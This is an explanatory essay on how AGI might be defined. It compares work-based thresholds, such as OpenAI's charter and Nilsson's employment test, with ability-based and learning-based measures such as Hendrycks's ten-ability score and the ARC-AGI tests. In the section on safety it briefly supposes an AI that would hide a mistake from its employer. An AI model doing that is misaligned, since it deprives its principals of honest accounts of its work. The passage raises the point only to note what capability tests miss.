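# Defining AGI by the work it can do with little supervision

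## What an operational threshold for AGI is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a disputed name for artificial intelligence whose competence is as broad as a human's. An operational threshold for AGI is a level of observable performance, measured by a stated procedure, at which a system counts as AGI. One widely used candidate is the ability to carry out complex, high-value tasks across domains with minimal supervision. Some researchers, companies and forecasters favour wording of this kind, but critics doubt that it captures what people originally meant by general intelligence.

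On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believes the company has reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra meets the definition, according to Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Johnson, a sceptic, replied in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here experts disagree* (2026) that no definition is stable enough to judge the claim against. The two could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about Brockman's claim.

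### Concepts, measures and thresholds

An operational definition ties a word to a procedure for checking whether the word applies. For example, the law treats people as able to drive if they have passed a driving test. Examiners can't inspect a person's ability to drive directly, so they ride with the candidate on real roads and record mistakes under fixed rules. Anyone who makes fewer than a set number of mistakes gets a licence.

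In a driving test, the concept is the ability to drive safely, the measure is the examiner's count of mistakes over the route, and the threshold is the number of mistakes at which a candidate fails. The testing authority can change the threshold by permitting fewer mistakes, or change the measure by adding a stretch of motorway, but neither changes what safe driving is. Someone who thinks that half an hour in daylight reveals little about driving at night in the rain is objecting to the measure, not the threshold. Arguments about AGI often confuse the concept, the measure and the threshold.

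The driving test also relies on what we already know about people. A candidate who copes with one town's traffic will probably cope with a street that was not on the route, because in people the two abilities go together. That inference is weaker for machines. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, says of school and bar exams that a machine with a high score will not necessarily be able to do what a person with a similar score can do. A pass mark borrowed from human testing may therefore need to be based on a much broader measure when the candidate is a machine.

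The physicist Percy Bridgman held a far stronger view of such definitions. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" by which people measure it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). His main example was length. People measure nearby objects with a ruler, but they calculate the distance to the moon from the time light takes to get there and back. Bridgman thought that these two sets of operations strictly define two concepts, though scientists may call both "length" for convenience if the two methods give the same numbers wherever both apply.

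Most philosophers now regard this as an extreme position, and using a test doesn't require it. A driving test can be evidence of the ability to drive without being all there is to that ability. Bridgman's condition for sharing a name is still useful for AGI, though. If one group measures AGI by paid work and another by psychological tests, they are using one word for two procedures, which is justified in practice only while both give similar results for the same systems.

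### Turing's replacement of the question

The best-known operational test in AI is older than the term AGI. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Alan Turing (1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He chose not to answer the question by defining "machine" and "think" because, if ordinary usage fixed the meaning of those words, an opinion poll would settle the matter, which he considered absurd. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typewritten messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's place.

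In Turing's imitation game, the concept is thinking, the measure is how often interrogators err, and the threshold is their error rate when a man plays in the machine's place. Turing also predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. Later readers often treat this figure as a pass mark. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version of the game in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 73 per cent of five-minute conversations. This was well above the 30 per cent error rate implied by Turing's prediction, but people continued to disagree about whether machines think.

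Turing anticipated the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking, yet play the imitation game badly because its thinking is so unlike a human's. He called this objection very strong, and answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine does play well. He therefore meant a pass to count as evidence of thinking, but a failure would prove little. He also thought the original question, whether machines can think, was "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but conceded that it could not be dropped altogether because opinions would differ on whether the game was an appropriate substitute. Work-based definitions of AGI now face the same doubt about whether the substitution is appropriate.

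### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on how new technologies might upset the military balance between states. Gubrud used the term for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can reason with general knowledge, and that can serve in essentially any industrial or military operation where human intelligence would otherwise be necessary. The systems had to be able to replace human brains in tasks such as running a mine, piloting an aeroplane or planning a battle, but they did not have to be "conscious". The definition includes both abilities and work, but mainly emphasizes work.

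Few people took the term from Gubrud. In *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel describes how it was coined again. Around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI", which seemed too controversial. Goertzel asked friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel dates the book to 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after Legg's suggestion. He also had reservations about the name, noting that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence means.

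The name caught on because it marked a contrast with the "narrow" systems that much of the field was building in the late 1990s, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, which did one thing extremely well. Mitchell told Scientific American that researchers took up "AGI" to draw their colleagues back to the older goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative aimed at everybody else. Mitchell says that as robots kept struggling to handle objects, definitions of AGI stopped including physical work, and the term came to mean what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Gubrud's example of a mine would no longer be included.

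The meaning of AGI has also shifted on how capable a system must be. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, George Musser (2026) separates generality from level of intelligence: a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models (programs trained to predict the next word of a text) were barely articulate but general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues on this basis that AGI arrived with those models. Many others now use the term for something well above human level. AI therefore met some older definitions of AGI several years ago but has yet to meet others.

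People proposed concrete tests for AGI long before Astra. In 2013, *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, listed four in what looked like rising order of difficulty. The first three required a program to fool half the judges in a thirty-minute conversation, a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar house, and a robot to enrol at a university and earn a degree. The hardest was the "employment test" of Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, which requires programs that can fully automate economically important jobs. The essay leaned towards Nilsson's test and suggested running it by listing such jobs and setting a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving exams for an American commercial driver's licence.

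### The four conditions

The phrase "high-value complex tasks performed across domains with minimal supervision" derives from tests like Nilsson's. Each of its four conditions is meant to exclude some systems from counting as AGI.

- *High-value.* The task must be one that somebody would pay well for. This excludes games and demonstrations, and it stops anyone from building up an impressive total out of trivial chores. Chess is the standard warning. In 1958, as MIRI recalls, leading AI scientists thought a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellect; machines have long since beaten the best players, and general competence did not come with the victory.
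- *Complex.* The task must have many steps that depend on one another, and must call for decisions that the instructions leave open. A pocket calculator does valuable arithmetic faster than any accountant, and this condition excludes it.
- *Across domains.* The system must do such work in many unrelated fields. Google's early driverless car did something valuable and complex with little help, but it relied on precise maps that Google had made of almost every road in advance, and it could do nothing except drive.
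- *Minimal supervision.* Supervision means the human effort that goes into briefing, guiding, checking or correcting a system on a task. This condition excludes systems whose results are good only because a person has divided up the job and repaired the mistakes. Without it, a spreadsheet in the hands of an accountant would count as an accountant.

Each condition is easy to satisfy alone, so the phrase depends on all four holding together. None of them contains a number. The Next Web (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra needs little human oversight to build financial models, prepare tax returns or develop video games. Most people would agree that this work is valuable and complex, but the phrase does not specify whether three fields count as "across domains", and "minimal" could mean a glance at the finished tax return or an afternoon of corrections. The phrase also does not specify how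 often the system must succeed. It describes a concept and suggests what to measure, but it becomes a threshold only when someone sets the quantities.

The conditions also don't specify how a system comes to do the work. MIRI imagined a "Kludge AI" that combined many narrow programs, and said it would not have general intelligence because it would not necessarily transfer what it learned in one field to another. A large enough kludge could still satisfy all four conditions. Whether that is a defect in the conditions depends on what "AGI" should refer to, and there are several schools of thought on that.

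### Rival definitions

Under a work-based definition, whether a system counts as AGI depends on the share of valuable human work it can do. Nilsson's employment test is one example. The best known is in OpenAI's charter, which uses the phrase "economically valuable work".

An ability-based definition of AGI specifies the mental abilities a system must have, such as reasoning, memory and perception. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the required level at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult".

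A learning-based definition of AGI is based on how efficiently a system learns skills nobody prepared it for. In *What is Meant by AGI?*, Bowen Xu (2024) requires that the system adapt to an open environment with limited computing resources. He points out that a program can solve many problems without learning anything if its programmers have told it how.

Others decline to set a threshold. In Musser's article, Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time.

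### What is under test

"An AI" can mean several things, and a verdict may depend on which one the tester means. A *model* is the trained program, which takes in text, images or other data and produces an output. A *scaffold* is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act, for instance by running code the model writes and returning the result. Together they make an *agent*, a system that pursues a goal through many steps, choosing each one based on the result of the last. Work-based definitions mostly concern agents, since a model that only answers questions cannot file a tax return. Scaffolds complicate the fourth condition, because if engineers write a special one for every job, some of the human effort has moved from supervising the work to preparing for it.

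A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. In the driving test analogy, it is the measure, and somebody still has to choose the pass mark and show that the score tracks the concept. On the day of Astra's release, Brockman announced that the reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI-3 was "saturated", meaning that scores were so close to the maximum that they no longer distinguished strong systems from each other. Walsh, another of the experts, replied in Information Age's report that ARC-AGI-3 tests fluid intelligence and efficient adaptation, which are only part of AGI, and that probably no single test could be enough, given the "general" in the name.

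### The points in dispute

Even when people agree on terms, the main disagreements remain. The deepest is over whether AGI should mean getting valuable work done, or whether that work is only a sign of the abilities, or the capacity to learn, that the term was meant to name. Critics of the work-based definition add that it replaces a question about intelligence with one about economics, and that whoever picks the tasks determines whether a system counts as AGI. Some people think no single threshold is worth defining, because capabilities develop unevenly and have effects whether or not a system is called AGI.

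People who define AGI by the work it can do have to specify how much of the economy's work a system must cover, how reliably, and with how many minutes of human help. They then have to find out how present systems do on real paid jobs rather than exam questions. Forecasters who choose different thresholds can give very different dates for AGI while expecting much the same technology. It also matters who announces that a system has met the threshold. The first people to say that Astra might be AGI were selling it, so they had a financial interest in the answer.

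## The case for defining AGI by the work a system can do

### From a list of jobs to a company charter

In 2005, Nils Nilsson proposed replacing the Turing test with an employment test, which would measure progress by the fraction of human jobs that machines could do acceptably. He took his examples from America's Job Bank, a list of more than 1,500 jobs. The sample that Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* reprints includes computer programmers, paralegals and financial examiners, as well as dishwashers, roofers' helpers, home health aides and marriage counsellors. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too hard. He answered by asking "Just what do you think human-level AI means?" and pointing out that humans do all of those jobs.

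MIRI records that Nilsson then amended his proposal to require only that we be able to automate the jobs, whether or not machines take them over in practice. Part of his reason was that many of today's jobs will probably disappear anyway, as buggy-whip making did.

He still thought of the employment test as a way to find out about intelligence. In the lecture *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008), he listed it beside the Turing test under the question of how we would know whether computational systems can be intelligent. He also held, in a sentence quoted by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), that real human-level AI would necessarily be able to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. If so, a system that fails at most paid work cannot be human-level AI. Concluding that a system that succeeds is human-level AI requires the further assumption that nothing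 less could do that work. Turing, by contrast, thought that passing his game was strong evidence of intelligence and that failing it was only weak evidence against it.

People now argue most over the definition in OpenAI's charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Nilsson measured the fraction of work that machines could do acceptably, whereas OpenAI requires them to outperform people and sets the threshold at "most" work. The charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares OpenAI's values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping, typically once the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

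OpenAI has not kept to one definition, though. When the charter appeared in April 2018, The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) summed up the goal as machines smarter than people. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* also defines AGI by ability, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Sam Altman's *Our principles* (April 2026) restated OpenAI's mission to make AGI benefit everyone without using either definition. A system could do most paid work without being generally smarter than people, so it could qualify as AGI under the work-based definition but not the ability-based one.

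### AI that works like an employee

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded DeepMind with Shane Legg, proposed a much more specific test. In *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* (2023), he imagines giving an AI $100,000 and a few months to earn $1 million on a retail web platform. The AI would have to research and design products, deal with manufacturers and shippers, negotiate contracts and run the marketing. A person would still approve various points, open the bank account and sign the papers. "We want to know what it can do," Suleyman writes, and he does not ask whether the machine is intelligent as such.

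Suleyman's test requires the AI to manage "complex real-world goals with minimal oversight", which is very close to the four conditions. But he calls a system that passes the test "artificial capable intelligence", and places it between the AI of 2023 and an AGI that he thought was further off. Anyone who uses his test as a threshold for AGI is setting the bar lower than he did.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, avoids the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and full of science-fiction baggage. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* defines "powerful AI" instead. Such a system can complete tasks that last hours, days or weeks "in the way a smart employee would", asking for clarification when necessary. It can use everything a remote worker can, including a mouse, a keyboard and the internet. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment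 through a computer. Its developers can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

The first item on Amodei's list, however, is an ability. Powerful AI must be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, in terms of "pure intelligence". But he explains this ability by the work the system could do, such as proving unsolved theorems and writing extremely good novels.

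RAND, an American policy research organisation, chose a work-based definition for its study of AGI forecasts, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). The study lists eight definitions in use and defines AGI as systems that match or beat people at most economically valuable work in many different fields. The researchers chose this definition to emphasise measurable task performance rather than whether a system pursues its own goals or transforms the economy. Unlike OpenAI's definition, theirs requires a system only to match people and doesn't mention autonomy. They acknowledge that OpenAI's definition doesn't specify which tasks qualify or what "most" means, and theirs has the same two problems.

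### Google DeepMind's levels

The most systematic attempt to organise such definitions came from Google DeepMind. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and drew six principles from them:

- A definition should concern a system's capabilities, whatever processes produce them.
- It should cover both generality (how many kinds of task a system can do) and performance (how well it does them).
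- The tasks should be cognitive or metacognitive. Metacognitive tasks depend on knowledge of one's own thinking, such as knowing when to ask for help. Physical tasks are not required.
- A system needs only the potential to do the tasks. Nobody has to have deployed it.
- Tests should have ecological validity, which means that they should resemble things people value in the real world.
- The definition should mark stages on the path to AGI as well as the endpoint.

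The principle about capabilities matters most for the work-based view, because under it a system doesn't have to be conscious or think as people do to count as AGI. The principle about potential generalises Nilsson's amendment. Sarma and colleagues point out that a company may keep a capable system to itself for legal or strategic reasons, but those reasons don't affect what the system can do. Morris and colleagues disagree about physical work with Nilsson, whose list of jobs included dishwashing.

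"Levels of AGI" classifies systems by performance and breadth. A narrow system does one task or a few, and a general system does a wide range, including learning new skills. An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better. A "Competent" system reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Competent AGI would therefore do at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of a broad set of tasks.

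In 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama 2 at the lowest general level, Emerging AGI, though they thought such models might be Competent at some tasks. They rated AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, as Superhuman but narrow, and DALL-E 2, an image generator, as Expert but narrow because it drew better than most people can. They added that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, since most users couldn't write prompts that produced its best images. Two of their principles therefore conflict, because judging DALL-E 2 by its potential made it an Expert, but a test that resembled ordinary use would have given it a lower grade.

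Those placements are now three years old. A later version of the paper renamed "Virtuoso" as "Exceptional" and kept the grid. Morris and Legg have since contributed to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which still considers what a system can do and ignores how it does it, but proposes scoring ten mental faculties, such as memory and reasoning. It compares systems with a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school, instead of with skilled adults. The systems it profiles are hypothetical, so it gives no new placement for ChatGPT or its successors. Burnell and colleagues don't regard their tests as a replacement for tests on complete pieces of real work. They expect tests of mental faculties to help explain why a system fails, and work tests to help predict its economic impact.

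### A verdict that people can check

One argument for work-based definitions is that people who disagree about what intelligence is can still agree on the results of work, such as whether a bank account holds $1 million. The term AGI appears in charters, contracts and forecasts, so it needs a test whose result people on all sides will accept. On this view, AGI should mean a level of performance at work. The blog essay *Beyond the Turing Test* replaces the question of whether AI can think with "can it hold down a job".

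How well this works depends on the job. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, tried something close to MIRI's idea of vocational exams in two pilot studies for *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*. It asked experts to judge how AI would do on 13 tasks from certification and licensing tests in six occupations. The tasks were more tangible than abstract skills such as literacy, but their complexity made the judgements hard to collect. Running the systems on the tasks would have removed some of the guesswork, though someone would still have had to grade the results. Suleyman's million-dollar test is far easier to check, but it's weaker evidence because a shop can get lucky with one product or make its money by cheating customers.

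It is also easier to show that a system is not AGI than to show that it is. Morris and colleagues note that a critic only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot. To show that a system has reached a level, testers need a broad set of tasks and must keep adding new ones. Morris and colleagues do not provide such a set, and DeepLearning.AI's *AGI Defined* criticises them for this. They also do not specify what percentage of tasks a system must pass, though they guess that it will be very high but below 100%.

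The argument from checking is therefore a good reason to measure performance on real work, task by task, but it doesn't support any particular threshold. Two people can accept every score and still disagree about whether the system is AGI, because one requires 80 per cent and the other 95.

### Effects on jobs, power and safety

Amodei has a more practical reason for defining powerful AI as he does. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) repeats his definition as the level of AI that raises concerns for civilisation. Amodei asks the reader to imagine 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. A national security adviser would worry about what they wanted, whether terrorists could use them, and whether a dictator or company could use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might cause mass unemployment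 or radically concentrate wealth.

The general argument is that people want to know when AGI arrives so that they can prepare for its effects on jobs, power and safety. Those effects come from what systems do, so a definition based on what systems can do should give better warning than one based on how they think.

Defining AGI by the work it can do is well suited to questions about power. Ordinary people get much of their bargaining power from their labour, so the main question is whether machines can replace that labour. Brynjolfsson warns of a "Turing Trap", in which AI that imitates people concentrates power and leaves everyone else with no way to improve their position.

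The argument is weaker for jobs. The computer scientist Ernest Davis points out that a new technology often transforms the whole process instead of doing the same thing people did. Email reduced the need for postal workers, although no email program can deliver a letter. Someone who counted only the human jobs that computers could do would have missed this effect.

The argument applies least well to safety. Amodei's first worry is about what the newcomers want, which a list of jobs they can do doesn't settle. Burnell and colleagues similarly distinguish what a system can do from what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. Two systems could do a company's accounts equally well even if only one would hide a mistake from its employer. Sarma and colleagues add that AI may become dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion before it counts as AGI under any definition.

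Even where effects follow from capability, they may not all arrive at the same time. Morris and colleagues associate job displacement with Expert AGI, and extreme risks mostly with the two levels above it. If they are right, a government that waits for one threshold will act too late for some effects and too early for others. The argument from effects therefore supports continuous measurement, perhaps with different warning levels for different dangers.

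### From tool to substitute

The case for a threshold is stronger for supervision. If a person has to steer an AI through a job, that person's hours limit how much work the AI can do. If the AI needs hardly any steering, an employer can add more copies without hiring more people. Suleyman says that an AI at this point is no longer just a tool for productive workers but "is itself a productive worker". It can then compete with people for work instead of only making them more productive, so this is a natural place to draw the line.

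Sarma and colleagues' own study is a good example of AI as a tool. Between October and December 2025, language models drafted most of the text. Human researchers set the outline, took the drafts through dozens of rounds of criticism and revision, and removed citations of papers that didn't exist. At the end, each of the four authors checked every reference. The models let a small team cover more literature more quickly but did not replace the researchers.

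The less supervision an AI needs, the more work one person can complete with it. Suppose a job takes a person eight hours. If an AI can do it with four hours of human help, one person can complete two jobs in an eight-hour day. With one hour of help, that person can complete eight, and with five minutes, 96. Output per person rises faster and faster as supervision falls, but there is no sudden jump until supervision reaches zero and the employer no longer needs a person for the job.

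Hardly anyone who defines AGI by the work it can do requires it to work with no supervision. Suleyman expects a small team of managers to oversee and double-check the AI's work. Amodei's ideal employee asks questions, and Morris and colleagues want an AGI to detect when it needs help. The computer scientist José Hernández-Orallo observes that where AI has had a large impact, people still work, but have moved to different tasks, such as setting goals, monitoring the systems and preparing their training material. If that continues, AI can replace people in one task and still create work for them in another.

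Supervision is also hard to measure from the outside, because a system can get much more of it than it needs. Morris and colleagues, who rate autonomy on a separate scale, stress that a more capable system makes less supervision possible without making it desirable. A hospital, for example, might keep a doctor in charge of a system that could manage alone. Only the supervision that a system needs counts towards a threshold.

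There is still a difference between a tool and a substitute. An employer has to decide whether to hire a person who uses AI or to use AI without that person, and the decision can change when supervision becomes cheap enough. But it changes at different times for different jobs. The argument therefore supports separate thresholds for jobs such as translation and bookkeeping, and defining AGI still requires deciding how many of these thresholds a system must meet.

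### Excluding narrow champions

A definition of AGI has to require many kinds of work, because "general" should exclude machines that beat every human at one task and are useless at others. Few people dispute this. "Levels of AGI" rates AlphaFold above the world's top scientists at predicting protein structures but doesn't count it as even the lowest level of AGI.

However, "most economically valuable work" doesn't guarantee breadth. According to DeepLearning.AI's article, agriculture made up 70 per cent of the world's work in the early 1900s, and OpenAI's definition would then have described the internal combustion engine. The comparison is a little unfair, because a tractor needs a driver and OpenAI's definition requires high autonomy. But a driverless machine that could plough, sow and harvest better than any farmer might have satisfied the whole definition, even if it couldn't do arithmetic.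 A threshold therefore has to specify both the share of work a system can do and the variety of that work. RAND's definition at least mentions both, because it includes most valuable work and a wide range of domains.

Requiring breadth also sets a standard that no individual meets. MIRI's essay concedes that its vocational exams would be a bit unfair, because probably no single human could pass them for a long list of jobs, though many unusually skilled people might pass nearly all of them with a lifetime to train for each. Nilsson's statement that humans do all of those things is true only of humans collectively. A system as versatile as an ordinary person would fail his test, so "human-level" here means the level of a whole workforce.

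It makes sense to require a minimum number of fields, because a system that works in only one or two isn't general, however well it performs in them. But this argument doesn't settle whether the minimum should be ten fields or a thousand. Nilsson didn't need to choose a minimum because he reported a fraction, which can rise from 20 to 60 per cent without anyone having to decide when machines became general.

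## The case for defining AGI by mental abilities or by learning

### Ten abilities of an educated adult

No single person could pass Nilsson's employment test, which makes it an odd test of human-level intelligence. In *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, and 32 co-authors instead took an individual as the standard. Under their definition, an AGI must match a well-educated adult in both the breadth and depth of its skills.

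Hendrycks and colleagues turned this into a score by borrowing from intelligence testing. Over the past century, psychologists have given people many different tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method, to find groups of tests on which the same people do well. The Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory sorts these groups into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and narrower ones beneath them, such as induction. Most major intelligence tests now follow it. Their score adapts ten broad abilities from the theory and weights each at 10 per cent.

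| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
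| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling things fluently without inventing them | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total (per cent)** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 for reasoning. Induction is worth 4 marks, deduction and theory of mind (working out what other people believe) are worth 2 each, and planning and adaptation are worth 1 each. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, theory of mind and planning, half marks for induction and none for adaptation. The adaptation test is a card-sorting game in which the player has to infer an unstated rule from feedback on each choice.

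The definition specifies kinds of task and gives sample questions but has no fixed exam, so assessors use the best tests they can find and grade the results themselves. This makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers, but two honest graders can reach different totals. Full marks require more than the phrase "well-educated adult" suggests. One sample question involves integrating an exponential function, which many graduates can no longer do. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that 100 per cent represents mastery of everything on the list, not a university degree.

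OpenAI has replaced GPT-5 several times since, so these totals are now useful mainly as an illustration of the method.

Hendrycks and colleagues explicitly define human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". One reason is that a product can earn billions without being general, as the iPhone has. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly considered defining AGI as AI that could generate $100 billion in profit, a standard that a popular enough narrow product could meet. Hendrycks and colleagues also want to leave out specialised know-how that most educated people lack, such as how to prepare a company's accounts, because lacking it does not make someone less intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that do almost every task, including physical tasks, better and more cheaply than people.

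The best argument for testing abilities separately is that a system's strengths can hide its weaknesses. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. Developers work around this by putting everything relevant, such as all the code for a program, into the model's context window, which is the text it can take in at one time. A search tool can similarly make up for a model's unreliable recall. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions", and argue that relying on the context window is expensive and fails on tasks that require days or weeks of accumulated experience. A test made up of short jobs may miss the lack of long-term memory, because the context window is good enough for them.

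### How an average can hide a missing ability

The total score in *A Definition of AGI* can hide a weakness too. Suppose one system scores 90 per cent on all ten abilities, and another scores 100 per cent on nine of them but 1 per cent on long-term memory storage. The second system has a slightly higher average, 90.1 per cent, even though it retains almost nothing it is told. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90 per cent and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

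Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes changing the arithmetic instead. He uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with one adjustable number, *p*. For *n* scores it is

((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, weak scores pull the result down further. At *p* = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. At *p* = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which weak scores pull down even more. The even system in the example gets 90 on all three. The forgetful one gets 90.1 on the ordinary average, 63 on the geometric mean and 9 on the harmonic mean.

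Fourati calculates the result for every value of *p* from −1 to 1 and takes the average. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27 per cent to 7, and GPT-5's from 58 per cent, its total in the version of Hendrycks's paper that Fourati used, to 24. He argues that abilities depend on one another, so a system is limited by its weakest part, and great skill at calculus can't make up for having no memory.

That is a good objection to the ordinary average, but the replacement has its own problems. A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, one millionth of full marks. He reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5, but it would be 0 without the substitution and 8 with a substitute a thousand times smaller. The overall score of 24 is much less sensitive to the choice of substitute.

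The result also depends on how finely the mind is divided into abilities. If Hendrycks and colleagues had counted memory storage and retrieval as one ability, GPT-5 would have scored 20 per cent for memory and had no zeros. That would hardly change an ordinary average, but it would noticeably change one designed to penalise zeros. Fourati also points out that GPT-5's 24 per cent is close to its score of 10 to 18 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. This is weak support, since percentages on two unrelated scales can be close by coincidence. It seems better to follow Hendrycks's recommendation and report all ten scores. Anyone who needs a threshold could then set a minimum for each ability.

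### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

ARC-AGI-2 belongs to a series of tests based on a different idea of intelligence. In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how much skill a system gains from a given amount of experience and built-in knowledge. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, uses this idea to define AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

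Efficiency is worth measuring because developers can raise a model's skill by giving it more practice. If two students get the same mark in an exam, one after a weekend's reading and the other after ten years of practising past papers, they are equally skilled on the day, but we would expect the first student to cope better with a new subject. A company can give its model the equivalent of many lifetimes of past papers. On Chollet's view, the resulting score measures the practice as much as the intelligence, so skill gained this way should not count as intelligence.

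*ARC-AGI-3* gives evidence that this happened to the foundation's own earlier tests. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The foundation kept the test puzzles private, but they closely resembled the public ones. A developer could therefore have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning, millions of times over. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning used the correct colours for the numbers in the grids, although the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. The model had evidently seen a lot of ARC material in training, though this doesn't show how much that material contributed to its score.

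ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, is designed to make practice less useful. It consists of simple video games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has up to five keys and can also undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games use notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity, but avoid words, numbers and cultural symbols. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept private another 110 that are harder and deliberately different.

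To score an AI on each level, the foundation divides the number of actions a good human player needs by the number the AI needs, then squares the result. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. This penalises systems that try everything until something works.

The foundation also does not count software written specially for the games in its official scores. It had hired researchers to build scaffolds around existing models using only three of the games, then tested the scaffolds on other games. In a variant of one game, a scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent. In another game, the same model scored 0 with or without it. The foundation says it does not want to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" such a system.

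Specially built systems have since become much better. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one built around an open-source Chinese model. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics processor with no internet access, and scored 75.56 per cent on the public leaderboard of the foundation's ARC-AGI-3 competition. Frieder attributes the score to many separate choices about design and training. He didn't train the model on the test games, and it had to learn each game's rules as it played, so the score doesn't come merely from memorisation. But under Chollet's definition, Frieder deserves some of the credit.

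### From under 1 per cent to 100

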